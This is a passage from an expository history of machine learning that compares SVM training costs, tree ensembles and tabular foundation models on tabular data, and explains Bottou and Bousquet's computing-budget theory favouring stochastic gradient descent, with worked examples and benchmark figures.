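Platt and Joachims timed their programs on the same task, predicting from census data whether a household earned more than $50,000. These are the times in seconds with a Gaussian kernel:

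| Examples | Chunking | SMO | SVMlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,605 | 35 | 16 | 8 |
| 11,221 | 11,911 | 781 | 431 |
| 32,562 | did not fit in memory | 7,750 | 3,850 |
| Growth of time with *n* | *n*^2.9 | *n*^2.1 | *n*^2.1 |

(Joachims used a slower computer. On Platt's machine, SVMlight would have taken about two thirds of the time shown.)

Across Platt's tests, SMO's training time grew at rates between *n* and *n*^2.2, and chunking's between *n*^1.2 and *n*^3.4. SMO was about 1,200 times as fast as chunking for a linear SVM trained on data from 11,221 households, but only about six times as fast for a Gaussian SVM trained on 49,749 web pages. Much of SMO's speed came from skipping zeros in the data. On an easy artificial problem with 20,000 examples, SMO without that shortcut was eight times slower than chunking.

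The new programs removed the memory limit, but training time still grew roughly as the square of the number of examples in the harder tests. Joachims calculated the time needed just to compute the kernel values for the support vectors once, and conjectured that no general method could avoid this step. In the largest census run, this step took 1,796 of the 3,850 seconds, so a better way of choosing weights could have saved at most about half the time. Bottou and Lin explain that if even the best boundary misclassifies a fraction B of the examples, about 2B*n* of the *n* examples become support vectors, and checking all *n* examples against them takes time proportional to *n*². On the census data, 36% of the largest training set became support vectors.

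If training time kept growing at the measured rate, SVMlight would have needed about two months to train on a million households on Joachims's computer, for a single choice of settings. Linear SVMs needed much less computation because they can store one list of weights instead of the support vectors, and SMO trained one on all 32,562 households in under three minutes. But a linear SVM can't produce the curved boundaries that kernels were meant to provide.

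### Rational choice or fashion

Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that neural networks had been out of favour in research for five years. They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had said that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and that those with "support vector machines" (SVMs) did better than average. This is the most often repeated evidence of the change, but it is a recollection without figures, and the correlation could mean that reviewers disliked the subject or that the papers were weaker. According to Intel's *The Oral History of AI*, Yann LeCun, who led the work on LeNet, described a period in which people ignored and mocked neural networks, and stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002.

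Chih-Jen Lin, who helped write the SVM package LIBSVM, thought that SVMs and neural networks gave similar accuracy when used properly. Simard and colleagues, who favoured networks, agreed that ordinary networks did only about as well as other methods on data without a spatial layout. With accuracy roughly equal, it was rational to choose SVMs because they needed less expertise. Labelled data were also expensive in the 1990s, so few people had enough examples for the SVM's quadratic training time to be a problem.

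People believed that training a neural network took "arcane black magic", but Simard and colleagues reached a record result on MNIST without momentum, weight decay or several other standard refinements. They suggested that some of these techniques had existed only to cope with slow computers. By 2003 hardware was about 30 times as fast as it had been eight years earlier, and they could run hundreds of passes through the data. If they were right, much of the labour that drove people away from networks in the 1990s made up for a lack of computing power.

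The benchmark results are evidence that fashion contributed to the shift, since a field guided by accuracy would hardly have dropped the leading method for reading images. The team's convolutional network had an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST, against 0.6% for the best SVM in their comparison, and LeCun says that convolutional networks held the best result throughout the period. The lead was small, however. With the same simple distortions of the training images, the convolutional network and the SVM both scored 0.6%. The network moved ahead only when the team added elastic distortions that imitate hand movements, which they did not try on the SVM. Extra images would also have increased the SVM's computing requirements more, because a tenfold increase in the MNIST training set makes the kernel matrix a hundred times larger, or 1.44 TB.

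The fear of local minima also seems to have rested more on common opinion than on evidence. Rumelhart and colleagues had rarely found them to be a problem in 1986. LeCun later told *Communications of the ACM*, in the article "Neural Net Worth", that really bad minima had turned out to be relatively rare and that larger networks were easier to train. But larger networks need more computing, so using them was a less attractive remedy in 1995 than it sounds now.

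Practitioners' behaviour is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the cost explanation. People who pay for their own computing and labour should respond to costs sooner than academics do, yet academics adopted kernel methods first. In a talk titled *Can Support Vector Machine be a Major Classification Method?*, Lin (2003) called SVMs a hot topic in research but not yet a major method, and cited a 2002 poll by the data-mining site KDNuggets in which neural networks and decision trees were still the main tools. Practitioners may have been slow to replace familiar tools, and good SVM software was only a few years old. Even so, the poll suggests that kernel methods displaced neural networks at conferences well before they did in ordinary use, if they ever did.

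The computing time and expertise each method required explain well why somebody with 5,000 labelled examples and no specialist would have chosen an SVM in 2000. They are a poor reason for reviewers to have turned against research on neural networks, because research should depend on future requirements as well as present ones. When training time grows with the square of the number of examples, a computer 30 times as fast can handle only about five and a half times as many examples in the same time. A pass of backpropagation through a network of fixed size takes time proportional to the number of examples, so the same computer can handle 30 times as many. Platt and Joachims had published the growth rates for SVMs in 1998, and everybody knew that computers were getting faster.

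## 2001 to 2026: random forests and boosted trees on tabular data

In the late 1990s, an exact kernel SVM would have needed about two months to train on a million rows of census data. Methods built from decision trees can train on a table of that size on an ordinary processor, because their training time grows only slightly faster than the number of rows. They became the standard choice for tabular data (rows and columns of mixed quantities, such as medical records or loan applications) and remained so for about two decades. Since 2025, neural networks have overtaken them on small and medium-sized tables, partly because the developer now does most of the training computation instead of the user.

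### Growing a tree

A tree-growing program starts with all the training examples in one group and looks for the test that best separates the classes. Suppose a bank has records of eight loans, four of which ended in default. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaults, so the whole group scores 0.5. A split at an income of $30,000 puts three defaults and one repaid loan on the low side, and one default and three repaid loans on the high side. Both groups score 0.375. A split at $25,000 puts only the three defaults on the low side, and one default and four repaid loans on the high side. These groups score 0 and 0.32, for an average of 0.2 weighted by size, so the program chooses $25,000. It then repeats the search inside each group until the groups are pure or too small to split.

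To find the best income threshold, the program sorts the examples by income and goes through them once, updating its counts. Sorting *n* values takes about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons. A reasonably balanced tree has about log₂ *n* levels, and each example appears once per level. If the program tries *k* features at each split and keeps the sorted order for later splits, building the tree takes roughly *k* × *n* × log₂ *n* steps.

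Only the order of each feature's values affects the tree, so incomes in dollars and the logarithms of those incomes lead to the same splits. The engineer doesn't have to put the features on a common scale, a step that beginners with SVMs tended to miss.

### Averaging trees and adding them in sequence

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, described a way to stabilise trees in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree in the forest trains on *n* examples drawn at random with replacement, and the program considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The forest then averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

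ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a forest of 100 trees has a variance of 0.505, and adding more trees can't bring it below 0.5. If the random choice of features lowers ρ to 0.2, the same 100 trees have a variance of 0.208. Each tree gets slightly worse because it can't always use the best feature, but the average usually improves.

A forest needs little tuning. Breiman proved that its error settles towards a limit as the number of trees grows, so growing too many wastes computation but does not harm the predictions. The main remaining setting is the number of features to try at each split, and the usual default for classification, the square root of the total, tends to work well. Each tree's sample also leaves out about 37% of the examples, which can serve as test data for that tree. A forest often comes close to its best result in the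 first training run, whereas the SVM search described earlier needed 500 runs to choose two settings.

Jerome Friedman gave the general form of boosting, which adds its trees in sequence, in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, described the version that became most popular. For each example, let g be the slope of the error measure at the current prediction and h its curvature. With the squared error ½(ŷ − y)², g is simply the prediction minus the true value, and h is 1. A leaf whose examples have slopes adding up to G and curvatures adding up to H outputs −G/(H + λ), where λ restrains the correction. The gain from splitting a group into a left and a right part is

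½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ,

where γ is a charge for the extra leaf.

Suppose four examples have true values of 1, 1, 5 and 5, the current prediction is 3 for all of them, λ is 1 and γ is 0. The slopes are 2, 2, −2 and −2. A split in the middle has a gain of ½(16/3 + 16/3 − 0), or about 5.3, while splitting off only the first example has a gain of 1.5, so the program chooses the middle split. The two leaves output −1.33 and 1.33. The program adds only a fraction of this correction, often a tenth, which moves the predictions to 2.87 and 3.13. It then grows the next tree on the remaining errors.

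Boosted trees tend to be more accurate than random forests but need more careful tuning. Too many rounds of boosting can fit the noise in the data, and the best number of rounds depends on the depth of the trees and the fraction of each tree's prediction that is added to the model. Different processors can grow a forest's trees at the same time, but each boosted tree depends on the one before it, so boosting can only split up the work within a tree.

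### What trees cost to train and run

Suppose an engineer trains a forest of 500 trees on a million rows with 100 features, trying 10 features at each split. The rough formula gives 10 × 1,000,000 × 20, or 200 million, steps per tree and 100 billion for the forest. If a processor core performs 100 million such steps per second (an assumed figure), training takes about 17 minutes on one core and two minutes on eight. Computing a kernel matrix for the same table would take a thousand times as much arithmetic as training the forest, because the matrix has 10¹² entries and each requires 100 multiplications.

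Each tree makes one comparison per level to reach a prediction. The forest needs about 10,000 comparisons if its trees are 20 levels deep. A typical boosted model of 300 trees, each six levels deep, needs 1,800. The soft-margin SVM at Bell Labs needed about ten million multiplications to read one digit. Trees consist mostly of comparisons and branches, which ordinary processors handle well, so neither training nor prediction needs a special chip.

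The main weakness of large random forests is their memory use. A tree grown to full depth on a million noisy examples can have hundreds of thousands of leaves, and 500 such trees may take up several gigabytes. A boosted tree with six levels of splits has at most 64 leaves, so 300 such trees fit in less than a megabyte.

### Body tracking on a games console

Microsoft's Kinect, a camera for the Xbox 360, measured the distance to each point in a room so that people could control games by moving. In *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images* (2011), Shotton and colleagues used a random forest to assign each pixel to one of 31 body parts, then estimated the positions of the player's joints from those parts. Each test in a tree compares depths near the pixel, which takes at most three pixel reads and five arithmetic operations, so three trees of 20 levels need at most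 300 arithmetic operations per pixel. The forest processed a frame in under five milliseconds on the console's graphics chip.

Training took far more computation. Growing the three trees from a million images took about a day on a cluster of 1,000 processor cores. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, that cost $1,200, or well under a cent for each of the millions of devices Microsoft sold. Every console had to run the forest about 30 times a second while a game used the same hardware, so a more accurate method that took 50 milliseconds per frame would have been too slow. Shotton and colleagues did not test a neural network, so their results don't show that only a forest could have met the time limit.

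### A contest between 179 classifiers

The best-known evidence that forests also won on accuracy came from Fernández-Delgado and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* They ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 data sets, most of them from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. On average, the best random forest reached 94.1% of the highest accuracy any classifier achieved on each data set, and the best SVM reached 92.3%.

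In *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) disputed the ranking. They pointed out that the study had not kept separate test data for the final comparison, so some methods were tuned on examples that later counted towards their scores. The study had also left out runs that ended in an error, which favours programs that fail on difficult data. Its own statistical tests showed no significant difference between forests and the best SVMs and neural networks.

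If the critics are right, accuracy gave people little reason to choose a forest over an SVM, and they more plausibly chose forests because they took less labour and training time. Athey and Imbens wrote in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) that machine learning researchers in general often discard methods with attractive statistical properties if they scale badly, and use ones that are easy to run on very large data sets.

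### XGBoost and the value of fast software

Chen and Guestrin published their paper on XGBoost, a free program for training boosted trees, 15 years after Friedman published his boosting method. They kept the basic method but changed how the computer carried it out. XGBoost sorts each feature once, stores the sorted columns, and reuses them for every tree. When a value is missing, the example follows a default branch learned from the data, so the search for splits can skip empty cells. For tables too large for memory, XGBoost tests thresholds only at chosen percentiles and reads compressed blocks from disk while the processor works on other blocks.

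Chen and Guestrin also reduced the time the processor spends waiting for data. A processor can fetch numbers much faster from its cache, a small memory on the chip, than from main memory. When a program goes through examples in order of income, their slopes and curvatures are scattered around main memory, so the processor repeatedly has to wait. XGBoost collects these numbers into a small buffer before it needs them, which roughly halved training time on large data sets.

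"XGBoost: A Scalable Tree Boosting System" reports a test that comes close to a controlled experiment on computing time. On a million simulated particle collisions, XGBoost took 0.68 seconds per tree, while the scikit-learn library took 28.5 seconds for the same kind of search. Both scored 0.830 for accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At those speeds, a 500-tree model takes less than six minutes with XGBoost and about four hours with scikit-learn. An older program in the R language took about a second per tree but scored only 0.622, because it took a shortcut in growing the trees.

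XGBoost spread quickly. Of the 29 winning solutions described on the competition site Kaggle's blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost, and eight of those used nothing else to train the model. Deep neural networks came second, with 11. Chen and Guestrin called scalability the most important factor in this success. They created XGBoost, so they are not neutral judges, and the share of winners who used it is weak evidence without the share of all entrants who did. But people already had boosted trees of equal accuracy, so accuracy alone can't explain why they switched programs. Speed may also improve accuracy indirectly, because a contestant who can train a model in six minutes can try dozens of ideas in the time that one run used to take.

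Boosted trees could also run on graphics processors (GPUs). *XGBoost: Scalable GPU Accelerated Learning* (2018) describes a version that runs the whole training procedure on them. Boosted trees did not require GPUs, though, which kept their cost down.

### Why neural networks did worse on tables

By the early 2020s, neural networks dominated work on images and text, and many researchers tried to extend that success to tables. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux tested whether those efforts had succeeded. They collected 45 data sets, limited most of the training sets to about 10,000 rows, and gave each method hundreds of random trials to find good settings. Trees led however many trials each method was given. Neural networks also generally took longer per trial, so a comparison by computing time would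 have favoured trees even more.

Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the data to find out why:

- When they smoothed the training targets, so that small changes in the input no longer caused sudden jumps, the trees lost much of their accuracy and the networks lost little. Tables often contain jumps, such as a benefit that stops at a certain income. Trees represent a jump with one split, while networks tend towards smooth functions.
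- When they removed the least informative columns, the gap narrowed, and when they added columns of random numbers, it widened. A tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it.
- When they rotated the data, replacing each column with a mixture of all the columns, the networks overtook the trees. Columns such as age and income have separate meanings, and trees benefit from treating them separately.

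This is good evidence that trees won on merit, because their assumptions suited the structure of the data and more computing did not remove their advantage. The explanation is still connected to limited resources, because a method that ignores the separate meaning of each column needs more examples as the number of useless columns grows, and for many tables no more examples are available.

The average advantage of boosted trees also did not make them clearly better on every data set. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh et al., 2023) compared 19 methods on 176 data sets. On many of them, the best network and the best boosted trees differed negligibly, or a little tuning of the trees made more difference than the choice between the two. Boosted trees did better on irregular data, such as columns with a few extreme values. The exception to the general pattern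 was TabPFN, a new kind of network that had the best average accuracy even though it could use only about 3,000 training rows.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, found that the ranking also depended on the computing budget. They examined 1,053 data sets, kept 51 that represented real tabular problems, and tested 16 methods on them. For most methods they tried a default and 200 random settings, each with eight training runs, or 1,608 runs for a single division of the data. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first when they used only each method's best setting, but a neural network called TabM took the lead when they combined models with different settings into one predictor. Networks had caught up, but only for users willing to train many models and run many of them for each prediction.

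Erickson and colleagues thought practitioners stayed with boosted trees mainly because software for neural networks on tabular data was less reliable and less well maintained. They presented this as an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits an explanation based on tractability better than one based on accuracy.

### Paying for training once

TabPFN reduced the training each user has to do by using one network for many tables. Its developers generate an artificial table, hide the labels of some rows, and train the network to predict them from the remaining rows. Repeating this for millions of tables teaches the network a general procedure for making predictions from a table. A user supplies labelled rows and new rows together, and the network predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Researchers call such networks tabular foundation models, and most are transformers.

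*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., Nature, 2025) described a version of TabPFN for tables of up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. Pretraining it on about 130 million artificial tables took about two weeks on eight graphics cards. Erickson and colleagues confirmed its lead on the 33 TabArena data sets small enough for it.

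Pretraining can also help neural networks overcome the disadvantages that Grinsztajn and colleagues had found, because the artificial training tables can contain jumps and useless columns. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues describe a generator that links the columns of each training table through randomly chosen functions, including tree ensembles. The generator also discards any table on which a small group of randomised trees cannot reliably beat a constant guess.

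Pretraining the network is economical only because many users share the cost. Each of the two largest Kumo models, one for classification and one for predicting numbers, took about 11,600 GPU-hours to pretrain. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the pair cost about $58,000. Tuning boosted trees for four hours on an eight-core machine costs $1.60 at an assumed 40 cents an hour, so the same money would pay for tuning on about 36,000 tables. If each table also takes an hour of an engineer's time at $50, the break-even point falls to about 1,100 tables. The developer's full cost also includes salaries and failed experiments, but NVIDIA gives the models away, so users pay none of it.

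Pretraining at this scale is still a barrier to smaller developers. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that leading models were trained on 40 billion to more than 100 billion rows. The paper's own test models were less accurate, partly because they were trained on only 6.4 billion.

### Costs on small and large tables

On small tables, boosted trees with fixed settings still need the least computing of the good options. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) compares methods by their prediction scores and the total computing they need for training and prediction. XGBoost had the best scores at the lowest computing budgets, taking less than 0.3 seconds, while pretrained networks led at higher budgets. When the user wants the best possible accuracy, however, a network can need less computing than the trees because it doesn't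 require tuning.

Trees have the advantage on large tables because a pretrained network has to compare training rows with one another. Qu and colleagues give the network's time to process a table of *n* rows and *m* columns as proportional to *n*² + *nm*². When a table grows from 10,000 rows to a million, *n*² grows 10,000-fold and *n* log *n* only 150-fold. Older networks were slower still because they kept a separate representation of every cell. According to *FTFM* (2026), comparing rows in one layer of such a network takes time proportional to *mn*², which for 100 columns is 100 times as long as in a design that first compresses each row.

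Compression and better use of memory have quickly raised the number of rows TabPFN can handle. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists a limit of 1,000 rows for the first version, 10,000 for the second, 100,000 for version 2.5 and a million for version 3. Reading a million rows takes TabPFN-3 about 107 seconds on one H100, a high-end GPU. It normally averages eight such passes, which would take 14 minutes if run one after another. XGBoost needed less than six minutes to train 500 trees on a million rows with 2016 hardware. The tables differed, so the comparison is rough, but even on a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars, the network's usual eight passes were no faster than a single training run of XGBoost, and the network saves time only by avoiding the hours of tuning that usually follow such a run.

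Predictions are where the costs differ most. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, tested both kinds of model on 153 data sets:

| Model | Hardware | Time to predict | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | one processor core | 1.2 ms | 0.876 |
| TabICLv2, a pretrained network | GPU | 151 ms | 0.908 |
| XGBoost trained to imitate TabICLv2 | one processor core | 1.9 ms | 0.882 |

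The measured gap in accuracy is probably somewhat too large, since CatBoost ran with fixed settings. The imitation kept only a fifth of the network's lead and beat CatBoost on just 51% of the data sets. On a table with 1,558 columns, where the network was slightly worse than CatBoost, the imitation did much worse than both.

Pretrained networks, like nearest neighbour in 1989, are slow because they keep the training rows and use them for every prediction. TabPFN-3 predicts a class by averaging the labels of the training rows, with more weight on rows that resemble the new one. Prior Labs reduced the delay by storing the results of its calculations on the training rows, and a prediction then takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds in batches of 100. For a million rows, the stored results take up 7 GB per pass, or 56 GB for all eight passes, whereas a boosted model with 300 small trees needs less than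 a megabyte.

The difference in cost is often small. The largest Kumo model takes less than four seconds to predict 1,000 rows, so a million predictions would cost at most $2.80 at the assumed GPU price, compared with less than two cents for CatBoost. A hospital or lender would pay $2.80 to avoid a few errors in a million. The delay and the need for a GPU are harder to accept. Tanna and colleagues give the example of a card fraud detection system that has to answer within two milliseconds. A network that takes 151 milliseconds would be too slow for it, whatever the price of GPU time.

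### Who leads in late 2026

Pretrained networks now lead on accuracy for tables of up to about 100,000 rows. TabArena and several similar benchmarks rank methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. In October 2026 the largest Kumo model stood first on TabArena with 1,962 points, ten ahead of another pretrained network, LimiX-2. The best tuned and combined trees were more than 300 points behind even the smallest Kumo model, so they would be expected to lose about 85% of comparisons with it. The lead over trees is not in serious doubt, but the order at the top is uncertain, since Kumo won only 49% of its direct comparisons with LimiX-2.

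Above 100,000 rows, the evidence is mixed. Prior Labs reported that on 13 tables of up to a million rows, which it chose itself, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees given eight hours of tuning. In *Beyond IID* (2026), Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues tested TabPFN-3 on the 22 largest of 142 data sets in a new benchmark, BeyondArena, and found that it did far worse than tuned trees and conventional networks. Their result deserves more weight because Purucker and several co-authors belong to Prior Labs and had no motive to make its product look bad.

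They also found that pretrained networks did badly when the test rows came from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. After they allowed for size, pretrained networks had a significant disadvantage only on these grouped tables and the very large ones. Across the whole benchmark, pretrained networks were clearly best on half of the data sets and matched the best conventional method on another fifth.

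Newer models have narrowed the gap without closing it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned combinations of conventional networks still have the highest scores on large tables. On tables with more than 100,000 rows, the largest Kumo model ranks ninth, behind TabPFN-3.5 and seven tuned networks and tree ensembles. The Kumo model reads at most 200,000 rows per pass, so each pass leaves out most of a million-row table. Its pretraining tables had no more than 60,000 rows, and longer tables take much more computing to train on. The final stage of pretraining, which introduced the longest tables, accounted for less than 2% of the training steps but 18% of the GPU-hours. The weakness on large tables may therefore shrink as computing gets cheaper.

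The best choice depends on both size and budget:

| Training rows | Best accuracy, with a GPU and no strict time limit | Ordinary processor, or an answer within a few milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | Pretrained networks | Boosted trees, sometimes trained to imitate a pretrained network |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Tuned conventional networks and boosted trees, with TabPFN-3.5 close behind | Boosted trees |
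| Any number, with predictions for new groups | Tuned conventional networks and boosted trees | Boosted trees |

Meta, the owner of Facebook, faced this choice for a program that predicts how fast a training job will run on each type of chip in its data centres. The program handles about 25,000 jobs a day and learns from about 750,000 past ones. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a prediction as correct if it is within 20% of the measured speed. On one day's jobs, Meta's boosted trees were right 83.3% of the time and the second version of TabPFN 79.1%. In a separate test on three other days, a neural network that also used a diagram of each job's calculations matched the boosted trees at 77.4%, but it needed a GPU and about 400 GB of stored diagrams. Meta kept the trees, which run on the processor of the machine that launches the job. The paper says these practical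 requirements "weighed as much as accuracy" in the decision.

The accuracy comparison was probably unfair to TabPFN. It used what Askari and colleagues call the baseline features, and their boosted trees scored only 72.3% before the team added better features and enlarged the model. The new features alone raised the trees' score by 8.4 points. Given the same features, a pretrained network released since 2025 might well have predicted more accurately than the trees, but it would still have needed a GPU for every job launch.

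## 2007: a theory of learning on a computing budget

Someone with a million labelled examples and an hour of computing time can train a slow method on a small sample or a fast method on the full set. Learning theory gave little help with this choice before 2007, because it dealt mainly with the number of examples and seldom with computing time. Léon Bottou, who had co-written the 1998 LeNet study, and Olivier Bousquet of Google presented a theory that included both at the 2007 NIPS conference. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2008) concluded that a training procedure can be very poor at minimising training error and still be the best choice when time is short.

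Bottou and Bousquet expected computing time to be the limiting factor more and more often. Nearly every computer generates data, so they assumed that the volume of data is proportional to the available computing power. A method such as the kernel SVM, whose training time grows with the square of the number of examples, would therefore take longer and longer to train on all the available data, even as computers got faster.

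### Three sources of error

Even the best possible predictor makes some mistakes, because identical inputs can have different right answers. A trained model's *excess error* is its average error on new examples minus that of the best possible predictor. Bottou and Bousquet divided it into three parts:

excess error = E_app + E_est + E_opt.

The approximation error, E_app, arises because the chosen family of models is too limited. The estimation error, E_est, arises because the model that best fits the training sample is rarely the one in the family that would do best on new cases. The optimization error, E_opt, arises because training stops before it finds the best fit.

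Suppose the best possible spam filter misclassifies 1% of messages and the best linear filter misclassifies 3%. Suppose also that the linear filter that best fits 10,000 training messages misclassifies 4% of new ones, and that the filter the program returns after a minute of training misclassifies 4.5%. The approximation error is then 2 percentage points, the estimation error is 1 point and the optimization error is half a point. Ten more hours of training could remove at most the half point of optimization error.

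### The budget problem

The engineer chooses the model family F, the number of examples *n*, and the tolerance ρ, which is how far above its minimum the training error may still be when training stops. Bottou and Bousquet wrote the choice as

minimise E_app + E_est + E_opt over F, *n* and ρ,
subject to *n* ≤ n_max and T(F, *n*, ρ) ≤ T_max,

where T is the training time. A larger family reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error and usually the training time. More examples reduce the estimation error but take longer to process. A looser tolerance saves time at the price of a larger optimization error.

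A learning problem is *small-scale* if it is limited by the number of examples. The engineer then uses every example and trains until the optimization error is negligible, which leaves the trade-off between approximation and estimation that statisticians had studied for decades. A problem is *large-scale* if it is limited by computing time. The engineer may then reach a lower error by leaving examples unused or stopping training early, and the best choice depends on how the training program works.

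Whether a problem is large-scale or small-scale depends on whether there is enough computing to process the data, not on the size of the data set alone. The census data, with 32,562 households, was a large-scale problem for anyone who had only a week for the 45-day search over SVM settings. A collection of billions of words is a small-scale problem for a company with more than enough computing to process it.

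### Why a poor optimizer can learn faster

Gradient descent calculates how the error on every training example changes with the weights, averages the results, and moves the weights one step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example at random and moves the weights at once:

w ← w − (η/t) × (gradient of the error on that example),

where *t* counts the steps and η sets their size. With a million examples, SGD makes about a million small corrections in the time gradient descent takes to make one. Each correction is noisy, because a single example may point in the wrong direction, and the shrinking steps gradually average out the noise.

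The next table gives Bottou and Bousquet's results for the two procedures, omitting constant factors. The model has *d* weights, and ν measures the noise in single-example gradients. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the training error near its minimum. The estimation error shrinks roughly as (d/n)^α, where α is between ½ and 1.

| | Gradient descent | SGD |
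|---|---|---|
| Time for one step | *nd* | *d* |
| Steps to reach tolerance ρ | κ log(1/ρ) | νκ²/ρ |
| Time to reach tolerance ρ | *nd*κ log(1/ρ) | *d*νκ²/ρ |
| Time to reach excess error ε, apart from the approximation error | *d*²κ log²(1/ε)/ε^(1/α) | *d*νκ²/ε |

The second row shows why specialists in optimization had a low opinion of SGD. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ takes gradient descent four times as many steps and SGD a million times as many. But a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ doesn't help when the estimation error is 10⁻², so a sensible engineer stops when the tolerance is about equal to the estimation error.

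The last row follows from that rule. An excess error of ε requires a tolerance of about ε and about (*d*/ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) examples. Gradient descent goes through all the examples at every step, so its time grows with their number. The time bound for SGD does not depend on the number of examples, so on a large data set SGD can reach the required tolerance before it has seen every example.

Suppose α is ½, the slowest rate, and the engineer wants to cut the excess error from 0.01 to 0.001. The bound on SGD's time grows tenfold. Gradient descent needs 100 × 1.5 = 150 times as many examples, where the 1.5 comes from the growth in log(1/ε). It also needs 1.5 times as many steps, so its bound grows 225-fold. If each procedure took one minute to reach 0.01 and its time grew in line with its bound, SGD would reach 0.001 in ten minutes and gradient descent in three hours and 45 minutes. Even if gradient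 descent used the exact curvature of the error, known in advance, its bound would grow more than 150-fold.

The factor of 225 probably exaggerates the difference. With ten times as many updates, SGD can process at most ten times as many examples, although at the assumed rate it would need 150 times as many. Bottou and Bousquet explained this by treating the SGD bound as a kind of guarantee about new examples, whose fast rate overrides the slow one. If that is right, the slow rate was too pessimistic for this problem, and the faster rate should apply to gradient descent too. With α = 1, the bound for gradient descent grows 22.5-fold, still more than twice the growth for SGD.

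### Tests on news stories

Bottou and Bousquet (2011) added experiments in an expanded version of the paper. In one, they trained a linear SVM to recognise a category of Reuters news stories, using 781,265 stories for training and 23,149 for testing. SVMlight took 23,642 seconds, or more than six and a half hours, and misclassified 6.02% of the test stories. SGD had the same error rate after 1.4 seconds.

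Most of that gap reflects the age of SVMlight. SVMperf, a newer program designed for linear SVMs, took 66 seconds, about 47 times as long as SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)*, Bottou's page of later benchmarks, lists LibLinear at 2.5 seconds and SGD at under one second. LibLinear also adjusts its solution one example at a time, so its speed supports the general idea even though it reduced SGD's lead.

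Bottou and Bousquet also compared SGD with TRON, using a slightly different error measure. TRON, a program that uses curvature, reached the minimum to ten digits in less than a minute. SGD could not reach that precision, but the error on new stories had stopped falling long before TRON overtook SGD, so the extra precision did not improve predictions. With a budget of one second, a conventional optimizer did much better on 30,000 randomly chosen stories than on all 781,265. SGD reached the same result much faster while running on the full set.

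Plain SGD was slower than LibLinear on another benchmark, which had 250,000 examples and 500 features. *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)* reports that plain SGD took 51 seconds and had an error rate of 21.95%, while LibLinear took 19 seconds and had an error rate of 21.86%. A version of SGD that averages the weights over many steps matched LibLinear's error rate in four seconds.

### What the theory leaves out

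All these tests used problems with a single lowest training error, as the theory requires. Bottou and Bousquet assumed a convex error function and models that are linear in their weights, and neural networks satisfy neither condition. *Optimization Methods for Machine Learning*, a 2016 tutorial by Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, listed SGD's large advantage on deep networks among the field's unsolved mysteries. Bottou told Facebook (2018) that SGD worked even better than predicted because of helpful effects that the theory had left out. The theory is therefore weak evidence about neural networks, although it seems to have underestimated SGD rather than overestimated it.

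The table also compares upper bounds, and a procedure with the worse bound may be faster in practice. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) partly answers this objection with a known lower bound. For the best-behaved convex problems, no procedure that uses only *k* noisy gradients can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/*k*, and SGD achieves this rate. The lower bound does not cover procedures that remember earlier gradients for the same examples. Their training time grows as (*n* + κ) log(1/ε), compared with κ²/ε for SGD. By these formulas, with κ = 100 and ε = 0.001, the procedures with memory are about 14 times faster than SGD for 100,000 examples, but SGD is about 70 times faster for 100 million.

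Bottou and Bousquet held the model family fixed, which is a more serious gap for the history of methods. They thought they could say nothing useful about the approximation error without also dealing with the choice of features. Their table can therefore show that SGD is a better way to train a given linear model, but not that a neural network is better than an SVM. Bottou described the result as favouring SGD for both. Later theorists have let the family vary. In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025), the approximation error falls as a power of the model's size, but the models are still linear.

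The budget problem also counts only training time, leaving out memory, labels and labour. SGD can require a lot of labour. Its results depend on how quickly the steps shrink, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)* notes that programming errors can go unnoticed, as Simard and colleagues had found with neural networks. The budget problem also leaves out the computation needed to run the trained model. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), including that computation for a language model shifts the best choice towards a smaller model trained on more text.

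### How rankings reverse

The form of the budget problem supports a broader conclusion than the table does. Suppose a flexible method has an approximation error of 1% and takes *n*² microseconds to train, while a simple one has an approximation error of 1.5% and takes 100*n* microseconds. Both have an estimation error of 1/√*n* and no optimization error. (The figures are again invented.)

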